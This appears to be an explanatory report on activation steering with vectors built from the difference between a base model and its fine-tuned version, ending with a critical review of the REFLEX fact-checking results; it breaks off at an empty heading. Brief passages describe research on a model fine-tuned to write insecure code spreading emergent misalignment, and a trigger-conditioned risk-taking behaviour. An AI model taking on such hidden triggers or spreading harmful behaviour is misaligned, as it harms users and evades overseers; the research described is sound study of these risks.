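# Activation steering from the disagreement between a base model and its fine-tuned version: effects on factual content and on style

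## Background: steering, fine-tuning, and the difference between content and style

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the intermediate numbers the model computes as it predicts the next word. The model's weights, the parameters set in training, stay the same. Researchers have built steering vectors for traits such as honesty, flattery, sentiment and emotional tone.

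Most of these vectors come from a single model. A newer kind comes from comparing a model with a further-trained copy of itself. It is unclear whether these newer vectors change the facts in the text, the wording, or both.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. The usual design, the transformer, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. The list that a model computes for one token at one layer is an activation, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

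In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described how each layer takes the current list, computes something from it, and adds the result back. They call the running total the residual stream. At any point it equals the token's starting list (its embedding) plus the output of every layer so far. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while the small networks between them, called multilayer perceptrons, work on each token separately.

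Steering can work because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and a vector that a researcher adds by hand enters the stream in the same way. Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so a vector added halfway through the model can affect everything the model computes afterwards.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses tens of trillions of tokens for today's largest models. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen dataset. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, says that fine-tuning generally covers narrower domains of knowledge and a narrower range of behaviour.

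In this report, the base model is the model that a fine-tuning run starts from, and the fine-tuned version is the model that the run produces. Many writers use "base model" only for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. Here, a chatbot already trained to follow instructions is also a base model if someone fine-tunes it further.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. For a large model that is expensive, and each new task produces another complete copy to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. They freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train only a correction to it, which they force to be the product of two thin matrices:

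W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r (the rank) is very small. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size given for GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the correction BA is also zero and training begins from the unchanged base model. On GPT-3, the method cut the memory needed during training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and run the result as an ordinary model of the same shape.

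Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on task scores when correctly configured, with about 67% of the computation. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compares the weight matrices and finds that the two methods leave them with very different structure. Two fine-tuned versions can therefore score alike but differ internally, and steering vectors are computed from a model's internal activations. Results for vectors built from LoRA fine-tunes may not carry over to vectors built from full fine-tunes, or the reverse.

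### The standard recipe: a difference of means

The usual way to build a steering vector needs one model and two sets of text. The texts in one set show a trait, such as a formal tone, and the texts in the other lack it. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on texts with the trait) − (mean activation on texts without it)

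To steer, the researcher adds v to the model's activation h at that layer, multiplied by a number α, the steering strength:

h′ = h + αv

Suppose an activation had two entries instead of thousands. If formal texts average (3, 1) and casual texts average (1, 2), then v is the difference, (2, −1). At a strength of 0.5, we add half of v to an activation, so (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). A negative strength pushes the model towards casual text. Steering doesn't change the weights, and *VIAS* (2026), which applies steering to organisational values, gives this as the main reason steering requires far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

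The recipe assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this as the idea that features such as refusal, emotion or sentiment correspond to a low-dimensional structure among the activations, in the simplest case a single direction. If a trait has no such direction, subtracting two averages still produces a vector, but that vector may not represent the trait.

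In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested how often this goes wrong with Contrastive Activation Addition (Rimsky and colleagues, 2024), the best-known form of the recipe. The researcher gives the model a question with two options, (A) and (B), one of which shows the trait, and records the activation at the token for the chosen letter. Tan's group shuffled the letters so that the vector would not just encode "A rather than B". Even so, the vectors often worked better when one particular letter marked the option with the trait, and which letter worked better varied between datasets. On several of their 40 datasets, steering pushed the model the wrong way for almost half of the inputs. They concluded that in many cases the vector may not correspond to the intended concept at all.

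The difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, wanted or not. If the formal texts in a collection are also longer or better informed, the vector will partly reflect length or knowledge as well as formality.

Steering strengths are also hard to compare between studies. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) explains that the typical size of the residual stream changes with depth and from one model to another, so the same α can be a small change in one place and a large one in another. Tan and colleagues tried strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 at one layer, while Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered every layer at once and recommended about 0.15, so we can't tell from these numbers which group steered harder. Because of this problem, *How Far Can You Steer?* also reports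 each intervention relative to the normal size of the activations at its layer.

### The other common method: a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations. It takes an activation h, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p(h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to separate activations from texts with the trait from those without it as well as possible. The weight vector w has the same length as h, so it can be used as a steering vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) builds vectors both by probe and by difference of means, from the same 50 positive and 50 negative samples.

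The two methods can give different directions. A difference of means treats every entry of the activation alike, whereas a probe can give little weight to an entry that differs on average between the two sets but varies too much within each set to separate them reliably. A probe that classifies well may still steer poorly, because it is trained to distinguish the two sets without any test of what adding w to the stream does.

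*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) sketches the history of using probes to detect truth. Alain and Bengio introduced probes for image-recognition networks. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. The same year, Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention, which fits one probe to each attention head (the independent units that make up an attention layer) and uses the probes' accuracy to choose which heads to steer. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that truth probes can fail on negated statements, which a probe that had found truth should handle. Marks and Tegmark concluded that such probes may have found other features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

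Wording could easily be such a feature. If the true statements in a dataset come from encyclopedias and the false ones from gossip sites, a probe can score high by detecting tone alone.

### Comparing two versions of one model

In everything described so far, one model processes two kinds of text. The two-model approach turns this around: the base model and the fine-tuned version process the same text, and the researcher subtracts one set of activations from the other. The subtraction makes sense because fine-tuning leaves the shape of the model alone, so each entry in one version's activations has a counterpart in the other's. Averaging over many texts gives the model-difference vector:

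v = mean of (fine-tuned activation − base activation), over the same tokens

This method has the advantage that nobody has to write matched pairs of texts, and accidental differences between two collections cannot affect the vector. However, the vector includes everything that the fine-tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) computed the activation differences between the two models on ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, then added them to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered unrelated requests. When a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced something like a baking manual. The paper describes the steered text as resembling the fine-tuning data in both format and general content.

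Another way to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version is to train probes on examples where the two disagree. Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) do this in *REFLEX*, a fact-checking method, and say that it separates factual content from style.

### What counts as content and what counts as style

Factual content means the claims a text makes about the world, which can be true or false. Style means the wording, order and tone in which the text presents those claims. Diallo and colleagues describe style as "how something is said rather than what is said", and compare it to a filter laid over unchanged facts. But steering with a vector built from "joyful" and "angry" comments may also change the claims. In their experiment, people rated emotional intensity and comprehensibility, and neither rating measures whether the claims stayed the same.

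One question with four answers makes the distinction concrete. Which is the largest planet in the Solar System?

| | Plain | Ornate |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Jupiter. | Ah, the giant of the whole planetary family is none other than Jupiter! |
| **False** | Saturn. | Ah, the giant of the whole planetary family is none other than Saturn! |

A vector that changed only style would move an answer to the other column in the same row, while one that changed only content would change the planet and keep the phrasing.

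Truthfulness is narrower than content. It is the share of a model's claims or answers that are correct, as measured by a stated test. If both answers are wrong, a model that switches from "Saturn" to "Neptune" changes its content completely but not its truthfulness score. Truthfulness also differs from consistency. Kong and colleagues distinguish output that conflicts with real-world facts from output that conflicts with the user's instructions, the supplied context or its own logic. A text can avoid all the conflicts in the second group and still be entirely false.

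The table separates style from content neatly because its example is simple. Deleting "probably" from "The drug probably shortens the illness" changes the style by making the tone more confident, but it also makes the claim stronger. If the trials are few and mixed, the hedged sentence was accurate and the new one overstates the evidence. A test that checks only whether the drug works would mark both sentences the same way, while a careful human judge would not. It seems right to count a dropped hedge as a change of both style and content, and to check what the test could detect before believing a report that truthfulness held steady. Ornate writing raises a similar problem because it is usually longer, and the extra length often adds claims, each of which can be wrong.

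The word "style" can also cover much more than tone. Kong and colleagues use it for reasoning style, the way an explanation reaches its verdict. An explanation that takes different steps will normally make different claims.

A vector could also change style and content together, turning a plain, true answer into an ornate, false one. The directions for style and content are then entangled, meaning that they overlap and moving the model along one also moves it along the other. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is near 1 when two vectors point in almost the same direction, near 0 when they are almost perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposing directions. Overlap is one possible explanation for cases in which steering for tone lowers accuracy.

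Another reason to expect a vector from two versions of a model to mix content and style is that fine-tuning datasets consist of whole texts, and every text makes claims in some style. A model trained on a thousand fact-checks learns the verdicts and the fact-checkers' prose together, and subtracting one version's activations from the other's does not inherently separate them. This raises the question of whether such a vector changes content, style or both.

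## How a steering vector is built from two versions of one model

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) give a detailed procedure for building a model-difference vector. To find out whether steering can spread harmful behaviour from one narrow task to unrelated ones, they used LoRA to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer programming requests with insecure code. The procedure is the same for any other fine-tuning.

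### The construction, step by step

Cao and colleagues ran 6,000 programming requests, with the answers removed, through both versions. The subtraction takes place token by token at a chosen layer. For token t of text i:

Δ(i, t) = h_ft(i, t) − h_base(i, t)

Here h_ft is the fine-tuned version's activation and h_base the base model's. The researcher then averages over the nᵢ tokens of each text, and after that over all N texts:

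d(i) = (1/nᵢ) Σₜ Δ(i, t)

v = (1/N) Σᵢ d(i)

Averaging in this order gives every text the same weight, however long it is. Suppose one entry of the activation shifts by 6 at each token of a two-token text and by 1 at each token of an eight-token text. A plain average over all ten tokens is 2, which mostly reflects the long text. The two-stage average is 3.5.

To steer, the researcher adds αv to the base model's activations at one or more layers, where α is the steering strength. A strength of 1 shifts the activations by the average amount that fine-tuning shifted them at that layer, which gives α a natural unit that it lacks when the vector is built from two sets of text. Cao and colleagues used a strength of 3 in their main experiments and added the vector throughout the prompt and over the first few tokens of the reply. At high strengths, the output degenerated.

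Steering at several layers at once can be a strong intervention even when the vector at each layer is small, because the same shift may be added more than once. The residual stream is a running total, so a shift that fine-tuning introduces at layer 10 will usually still be present at layers 11 and 12. If the shift has size 2 and appears at all three layers, adding all three vectors at α = 1 moves the stream by about 6.

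Researchers also differ in which text they use and which version they steer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averaged the activation differences at the middle layer over 10,000 web texts, separately for each of the first five token positions, which gave five vectors. It added each vector to the fine-tuned version at the highest strength that kept the output coherent. Steering the fine-tuned version exaggerates a change already there, whereas steering the base model tests whether the vector can supply what fine-tuning taught.

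Cao and colleagues do not assume that the resulting direction is harmful, but test this afterward. A claim that the direction represents factual content or style would also need testing.

### An invented example with three axes

Suppose that an activation had only three entries, and that we knew what each one meant. The first tracks whether the model treats a claim as true, the second tracks tone and the third tracks topic. Someone fine-tunes the model on a set of formal medical articles, some of which contain errors. We then run three texts through both versions and subtract:

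| Text | Fact | Tone | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fact unchanged) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B (fact unchanged) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C (fact flipped from true to false) | −3 | 1 | 2 |

Fine-tuning made the model more formal and more medical on all three texts, and it introduced one factual error. The average of the three rows is (−1, 1, 2). The largest component is topic, so using this vector to shift facts would mostly produce medical prose.

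If we keep only text C, where the versions disagree about the fact, the vector is (−3, 1, 2). The fact entry is three times as large as in the plain average, while the tone and topic entries are unchanged. The absolute cosine similarity with the fact axis rises from about 0.41 to 0.80. To move the fact entry by −3, the plain average needs a strength of 3, which also moves tone by 3 and topic by 6. The selected vector needs a strength of 1, so it still moves tone and topic, but only by 1 and 2.

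To clean it up, we can subtract the average of the texts whose facts did not flip:

(−3, 1, 2) − (0, 1, 2) = (−3, 0, 0)

This isolates the fact part only because fine-tuning shifted tone and topic by the same amount in every text. If it had shifted text C's tone by 2 instead of 1, the result would be (−3, 1, 0), and some tone would remain. Uneven shifts are quite likely in practice, because the facts that fine-tuning spoils may be obscure or appear in longer or more technical texts, and fine-tuning may shift the tone of such texts by a different amount.

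*AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists accidental differences between the two collections of texts used in an ordinary contrast, such as differences in length, syntax and answer format. Running the same texts through two models avoids this problem. Sorting those texts by outcome brings it back, because the texts that flipped and the texts that did not are two different collections.

A related subtraction is in common use for single-model vectors. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a heuristic for cases with no matched counterexamples: take the average over the examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average over the full dataset. Applied to our three texts, this gives

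(−3, 1, 2) − (−1, 1, 2) = (−2, 0, 0)

The vector points in the same direction as before but is a third shorter, because text C is a third of the dataset. So it makes little difference which of the two averages we subtract, as long as we adjust the strength. Subtracting either one relies on the other shifts being constant.

The entries of a real activation are unlabeled, so researchers can't tell by inspecting a difference vector how much of it concerns facts. They have to steer with it and measure what changes.

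### Other ways to get a direction

The nearest relative of this construction replaces the second model with a second text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, wanted a model to write in a particular person's style. Their method, StyleVector, takes a prompt that the person has answered before, such as an article in need of a headline, and asks a general-purpose language model to answer it too. The idea is that the person's answer has content and personal style, while the machine's answer has only the content. One model, Llama-2-7B-chat, then reads both, and the researchers subtract its activations at the last token:

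v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the prompt, yᵢ is the person's answer and ŷᵢ is the neutral answer. The system does no fine-tuning and stores one vector per person, which takes about 1/1,700 of the space of a LoRA adapter.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six writing tasks. Its scores on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with what the person actually wrote, were higher than the unsteered model's by between 0.2% (for abstracts) and 25.8% (for titles of scholarly papers). Matching the person's claims can raise the score as well as matching their style, so these results can't show that the vector carries style alone. The neutral answer may also make different claims from the person's. If two reviews of the same book praise different chapters, subtracting one from the other would leave that difference in the vector.

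Style and content can be hard to tell apart in a steering vector. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the tokens closest to the vector for a person who writes headlines about child safety included a colon, "for" and the end of the word "Tips". The colon is clearly style, but "Tips" is harder to classify, because a headline that offers tips describes a different article from one that reports an event. Zhang and colleagues say that the subtraction may not separate style from content as well as possible.

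Contrastive weight steering does the subtraction on the weights and never touches the activations. The researcher fine-tunes two copies of one model, one on answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and the other on answers that show its opposite. The difference between the two sets of weights is the direction:

w = θ₊ − θ₋

The researcher then adds a multiple of w to the model's weights. Both copies learn from answers to the same questions, so much of what they learn about topic and format should cancel in w. This deliberately does what the last subtraction in the three-axis example did, and it also works only to the extent that the shared changes are the same in both copies.

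The result's effect depends on the input, so it is not a steering vector in the sense used here. If a weight matrix W changes by ΔW, the layer's output changes by ΔW·h, which varies with the activation h. This dependence on the input may matter for content. The method's developers report that on tests of flattery unlike the training data, activation steering was surprisingly weak, while weight steering was better at changing the substance of the answer and not only its tone. They tried only one activation steering method, so this is weak evidence against activation steering in general.

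It is also possible to start from a fine-tuned adapter and convert it into a steering vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, treat a LoRA adapter as something with a dial. At s = 0 the adapter is off and the model is the base model, and at s = 1 it is fully on. They calculate how fast each entry of the activation begins to change as the dial leaves zero, and average this rate over M texts:

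v = (1/M) Σₘ ∂h(xₘ, s)/∂s, taken at s = 0

A model-difference vector instead compares the activations at s = 0 and s = 1. This difference equals the initial rate of change if the activation changes in a straight line as s rises. If one entry equals 2 + 3s + s², however, its initial rate of change is 3, but the full difference is 4. Kunda and colleagues show that the size of the second derivative limits this error. In this example the second derivative is 2, and half of it times s² gives a limit of 1 at s = 1, which is exactly the gap. Averaging over texts adds another error, which grows as the rate varies more between texts. Kunda and colleagues also developed a way of combining adapters that keeps the second derivatives small.

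They tested the method on three habits of style: answering through overcomplicated analogies, putting everything in bullet points, and writing in archaic, exaggerated language. A classifier judged whether each reply showed the intended habit. On average over three models, their best version succeeded 46.4% of the time when steering at one layer, against 30.3% for the best competing method. Most of the gain came from a single model:

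| Model | First-order steering | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 31.3% |

None of the competing methods was a plain model-difference vector, so we don't know whether the derivative works better than simple subtraction. The experiment also didn't measure whether the answers stayed true. It does show that a vector derived from an adapter can carry some of the style the adapter learnt. Combining the adapters directly reached about 80%, but the adapters changed the weights in every layer, so we can't tell from the gap how much the conversion lost.

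### When a fixed vector can stand in for fine-tuning

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering should be considered a way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning and prompting. In their comparison, steering with activation differences needs little data and is easy to undo, but the evidence on whether its effects generalise is mixed. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect of a particular fine-tuning run one fixed vector can reproduce.

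Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, approach this with a theoretical device that they call the oracle:

δ = h_ft − h_base

For each token, the oracle computes δ, the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. Adding δ to the base model's activation gives exactly the fine-tuned model's activation. The oracle is impractical as a steering method because it requires running the fine-tuned model. Building a model-difference vector starts with the same subtraction, then averages the results. A fixed vector can replace the oracle perfectly only if δ is the same for every token of every text.

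When δ varies, the average is still the single replacement with the smallest squared error, and the error that remains is the variance of the shifts. In the three-axis example, the average (−1, 1, 2) reproduces the shifts in tone and topic exactly. It gets the fact wrong for every text, making A and B worse by 1 and giving C only a third of the shift that fine-tuning did. This suggests that a fixed vector will reproduce changes that fine-tuning makes everywhere, such as a more formal tone, but will do poorly on changes that differ from one claim to the next. A fixed vector could still work for facts if fine-tuning pushed all of them the same way, for instance by making the model doubt every claim.

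Adila and colleagues work out how a change to the weights relates to a change to the activations. They look at the multilayer perceptron (MLP) inside each layer. In most current models it has this form, where φ is a fixed non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry:

MLP(h) = W_d (φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

If fine-tuning changes W_g by a small amount ΔW_g, the product W_g h changes by ΔW_g·h. Adding Δh to the activation h changes it by W_g·Δh. To a first approximation, the two changes have the same effect on this part of the network if W_g·Δh = ΔW_g·h, and the same reasoning applies to W_u. The Δh that satisfies this equation generally depends on h, so it varies from token to token.

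Adila and colleagues steer after the whole layer has added its results to the residual stream, which is also where researchers usually add model-difference vectors. Steering before the MLP cannot fully account for a change to the MLP's output matrix W_d, and steering just after it would miss changes in the attention part of the layer. In a Llama model that Adila's team examined, the MLP accounted for only 40% to 70% of the size of a layer's output.

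Fine-tuning and steering can produce different functions. In a simplified layer that outputs x + F(x), where x is the input and F(x) is the MLP's contribution, fine-tuning the output weights can rescale F(x) but cannot change x. Steering acts after the sum, so it cannot adjust x and F(x) separately. Adila and colleagues prove that using both methods together allows almost any combination of x and F(x), which neither can achieve alone.

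They illustrate this with F(x) = ReLU(x), a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Some numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose that fine-tuning doubles F, and compare two kinds of steering, one that multiplies the output by 1.5 and one that adds a fixed amount:

| | x = 2 | x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: x + F(x) | 4 | −2 |
| Fine-tuned: x + 2F(x) | 6 | −2 |
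| Steered by multiplying: 1.5(x + F(x)) | 6 | −3 |
| Steered by adding the average difference, 1 | 5 | −1 |

Fine-tuning shifts the output for the first input by 2 and does not change the output for the second. Multiplying gives the correct output for the first input but not for the second. The fixed vector in this example is the average of the two shifts, which is 1, so adding it gives the wrong output for both inputs.

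Adila and colleagues report that steering comes within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% of the model's parameters. That result is for small trained networks that compute a different shift for each activation. They also trained plain vectors, one per layer, and tested them on six tasks that included reading comprehension, science questions and arithmetic. The vectors' average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B they matched full fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but on Qwen 3 4B they fell 11.8 points behind on ListOps, which requires working through long nested lists of operations.

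These figures show that fixed vectors can be very effective, but the figures don't apply directly to model-difference vectors. Adila and colleagues trained their vectors on each task at every layer, so the vectors could be optimized for that task. A model-difference vector is an average, computed without testing whether it improves an answer. The equivalence also holds only for small changes and may break down for large ones.

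### Fine-tuning runs that add one direction

In some cases, fine-tuning does little more than add a vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that pick up a hidden idea from scattered training examples and then use it in new settings. In one task, a model trained on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities can then name the real city and answer other questions about it. In another task, the model learns to choose the risky option in many invented situations and can then describe itself as a risk-taker.

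Wang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vectors each adapter added to that layer's output for 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The adapters had rank 64, so they could have added vectors in 64 independent directions. But when the vectors were compared in pairs, nearly all the cosine similarities were close to 1 for tokens from both texts.

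They conclude that the adapter in effect adds a constant steering vector, but their measurement supports a slightly weaker claim. It shows that the adapter adds vectors along one line, but the length of those vectors could vary from token to token, because cosine similarity ignores length. They also plotted absolute values, so vectors pointing in opposite directions would count as a match.

Wang and colleagues extracted the common direction from an adapter, scaled it to the average length of the adapter's additions, and used it as a fixed steering vector on the original model. When the task was to identify the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch did better, and equalled or beat the adapters on every task except one that involved a hidden trigger. A fixed vector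 was therefore enough for those other tasks, although averaging the differences was not the most reliable way to find it.

The city task also shows that a fixed vector can carry factual content, since one trained vector was enough to identify the city on some of the test questions. But Wang and colleagues added that vector only at the codename's tokens, which already indicated which city the fact was about. Adding a vector to every token doesn't provide that information.

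The task with the hidden trigger complicates the argument about averages. The model learns to take risks when a certain phrase appears in the prompt and to avoid them otherwise. A trained vector, always added at the last token, got almost every new example of the same kind right, even though the vector is the same whether or not the phrase is there. Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation: the vector changes the last token's attention query, so it has an effect only when the prompt contains the phrase. Later layers can turn a constant shift into behaviour that depends on the input. Both the vector and the adapter failed the broader test, in which the model had to report that it had such a trigger.

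Wang and colleagues compared their trained vectors with the obvious alternative, subtracting the activation for the codename from the activation for the real name. Both worked in early layers, but their cosine similarity was very low. Vectors from training runs that differed only in their random starting point were also far from parallel. Very different directions can evidently produce the same behaviour, so a low cosine similarity between two steering vectors does not by itself show that one carries facts and the other style.

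## What the fact-checking experiments found

Kong and colleagues tested REFLEX on claims that professional fact-checkers had judged. The fine-tuned version gives a verdict with an explanation. The team derived an inference vector from claims whose verdicts fine-tuning corrected, and a knowledge vector from claims whose verdicts it made wrong. They interpret the first as reasoning style and the second as damaged factual knowledge.

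### The three datasets

*A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection* (2022) introduced two datasets, RAW-FC, with labels from the fact-checking site Snopes, and LIAR-RAW, with labels from PolitiFact. It paired the claims with raw reports because a finished fact-check is not always available for breaking news. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and added questions and answers based on online evidence.

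| Dataset | Original labels | Labels used for REFLEX | Training claims | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-FC | true, half-true, false | the same | 1,612 | 200 |
| LIAR-RAW | six, from "pants on fire" to "true" | true, half-true, false | 6,168 | 855 |
| AVeriTeC | supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence | the first three | 2,873 | 456 |

The main score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100. For each label, it combines precision (the share of claims given that label that were labeled correctly) with recall (the share of claims that should get the label and do), then averages the labels' scores with equal weight. On AVeriTeC, the 33 test claims with too little evidence therefore count as much, as a group, as the 303 refuted ones.

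AVeriTeC was by far the easiest of the three because the models received evidence collected by human annotators along with each claim. Fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B scored 84.62 without steering and 84.61 with it. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists accuracies between 41.5% and 75.2% for other systems, but those systems had to choose among all four labels and did not start with the annotators' evidence.

### Verdict scores

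In the main comparison, LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, was given only the claim to check. On RAW-FC, the base model scored at most 35.61. Fine-tuning raised the score to 60.59, and steering raised it further to 64.99.

Two of the rival systems came close. L-Defense, from *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (2024), learns from opposing explanations that ChatGPT writes, and scored 61.20. RAV, from *Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025), scored 59.19. One of its three agents asks questions about the claim, another answers them and the third chooses the label.

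Kong's team describes 64.99 as state of the art, but *When retrieval outperforms generation* (2025) reports 65.58 on the same dataset for DeReC, a system that retrieves evidence and classifies the claim without writing an explanation. Kong's team lists DeReC at 64.61 in its own comparison. These differences are too small to rank the two systems.

On 200 test claims, a gain of 4.40 points means about nine more correct verdicts. Kong and colleagues resampled the test claims and got 95% confidence intervals of about ±6.6 points around both the unsteered and the steered score. They call the gain statistically stable, although the intervals overlap heavily. This overlap doesn't rule out a real gain, because both models judged the same claims. A confidence interval for the difference, or a count of the verdicts that steering fixed and broke, would show whether the gain is statistically reliable,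 but the team published neither.

The REFLEX team tried eight steering strengths at each of the 32 layers, or 256 combinations for each vector, and kept the one that most increased the probability of the correct verdict. They do not say whether they measured this on validation claims or test claims. If they used the test claims, some of the gain comes from choosing a combination that happened to do well on those claims.

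The evidence given for the selection rule is a correlation of 0.92, across 12 settings, between the change in probability and macro-F1. One of those settings, at layer 1, badly damaged the model and cut its score to 48.64. The correlation across the other 11 settings is about 0.30.

On LIAR-RAW, steering with a vector built on RAW-FC raised the reported score from 43.05 after fine-tuning to 50.59. REFLEX vectors built on LIAR-RAW itself gave scores between 42.77 and 43.73, almost the same as fine-tuning alone.

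Kong's team does not directly compare REFLEX's verdicts with those of other systems on LIAR-RAW, because REFLEX chose among three labels and the others chose among six. For example, calling a "barely true" claim "false" is a mistake with six labels but not with three. L-Defense's 30.53 and REFLEX's 50.59 are therefore scores on different tasks, even though they appear in the same results table.

### The 465 examples

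REFLEX reached its RAW-FC score with 465 self-selected examples, while L-Defense trained a smaller model on 32,240 explanations generated by GPT-3.5. Kong's team presents this as evidence that REFLEX uses data efficiently.

The 465 examples come from the RAW-FC training claims on which the base and fine-tuned models disagreed. In the best setup, fine-tuning corrected 517 verdicts and made 105 correct ones wrong, for a total of 622 disagreements. The paper does not explain why only 465 were used. The best-performing vector was an inference vector, built only from claims whose verdicts fine-tuning corrected, and 465 is about 90% of 517, so the team may have set aside the other 10%.

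The comparison with L-Defense makes REFLEX look somewhat better than it should. REFLEX uses the 465 examples only to build the vector. The earlier fine-tuning used all 1,612 training claims, each with a human-written explanation.

### Ratings of the explanations

An older ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on four scales. Misleadingness measures how much the explanation disagrees with the claim's true label, which the model could see, so lower is better. Informativeness measures how much background the explanation adds, soundness measures whether it seems valid and logical, and readability covers grammar and flow.

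The best verdicts and the least misleading explanations came from different vectors. These are the RAW-FC results:

| | Macro-F1 | Misleadingness | Informativeness | Soundness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 60.59 | 1.90 | 4.78 | 4.82 | 4.55 |
| Vector with the best verdicts | 64.99 | 2.00 | 4.89 | 4.83 | 4.81 |
| Vector with the best misleadingness score | 62.64 | 1.79 | 4.88 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
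| L-Defense (ChatGPT version) | 61.20 | 1.91 | 4.17 | 4.41 | 4.49 |

Kong's team uses the third row when comparing its explanations with those of other systems. The vector in that row comes from comparing two fine-tuned models, one trained to give only verdicts and one trained to explain them as well, rather than a base model and its fine-tuned version. The team notes that this kind of steering is not specific to REFLEX.

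In an earlier preprint, Kong and colleagues used the second row instead, so they had to explain a rise in misleadingness. They attributed it to "the strong disentanglement between verdict accuracy and explanation style". In the published version, they treat lower misleadingness as a sign that the method works. If both a rise and a fall count as evidence that the method separates accuracy from style, the misleadingness rating can't test whether it does.

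Ten undergraduates also rated explanations for 30 RAW-FC claims without knowing which system wrote them. For the best REFLEX variant, misleadingness fell from 2.35 to 1.75, while soundness rose from 3.36 to 3.92 and readability from 2.62 to 3.96. L-Defense's ChatGPT version scored 1.97 on misleadingness. In the preprint, where the rated text apparently came from the vector that gave the best verdicts, REFLEX scored 2.19 on misleadingness, worse than L-Defense. Three other undergraduates compared pairs of steered and unsteered explanations across the test sets. They found the steered ones no more misleading in most settings, but there were exceptions with Qwen-3-8B, the study's second model.

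Steering may not explain all of these improvements. REFLEX also deletes repetitive passages from the finished explanation, and on RAW-FC the trimmed version is about a third as long as the unsteered one. The team did not rate unsteered explanations after similar trimming, so the readability gain in particular could come mainly from the deletions.

The automatic judge also seems to have missed errors. Explanations that defend a wrong verdict should be much more misleading than those that defend a correct one, but for text steered with inference vectors, their average misleadingness scores were nearly the same (1.91 and 1.89).

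In one published example, the model was given the true claim that the actor Tom Hanks is related to the television host Fred Rogers. The unsteered model traced the link through Hanks's paternal grandmother. After steering with an inference vector, the model traced it through his mother, and called Rogers both her first cousin once removed and Hanks's great-great-uncle. ChatGPT, which the team used to double-check the annotators, called the steered explanation clear and accurate. The verdict was "true" with and without steering, but the vector, which is supposed to carry reasoning style, changed the factual claims in the explanation.

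### Each kind of vector alone

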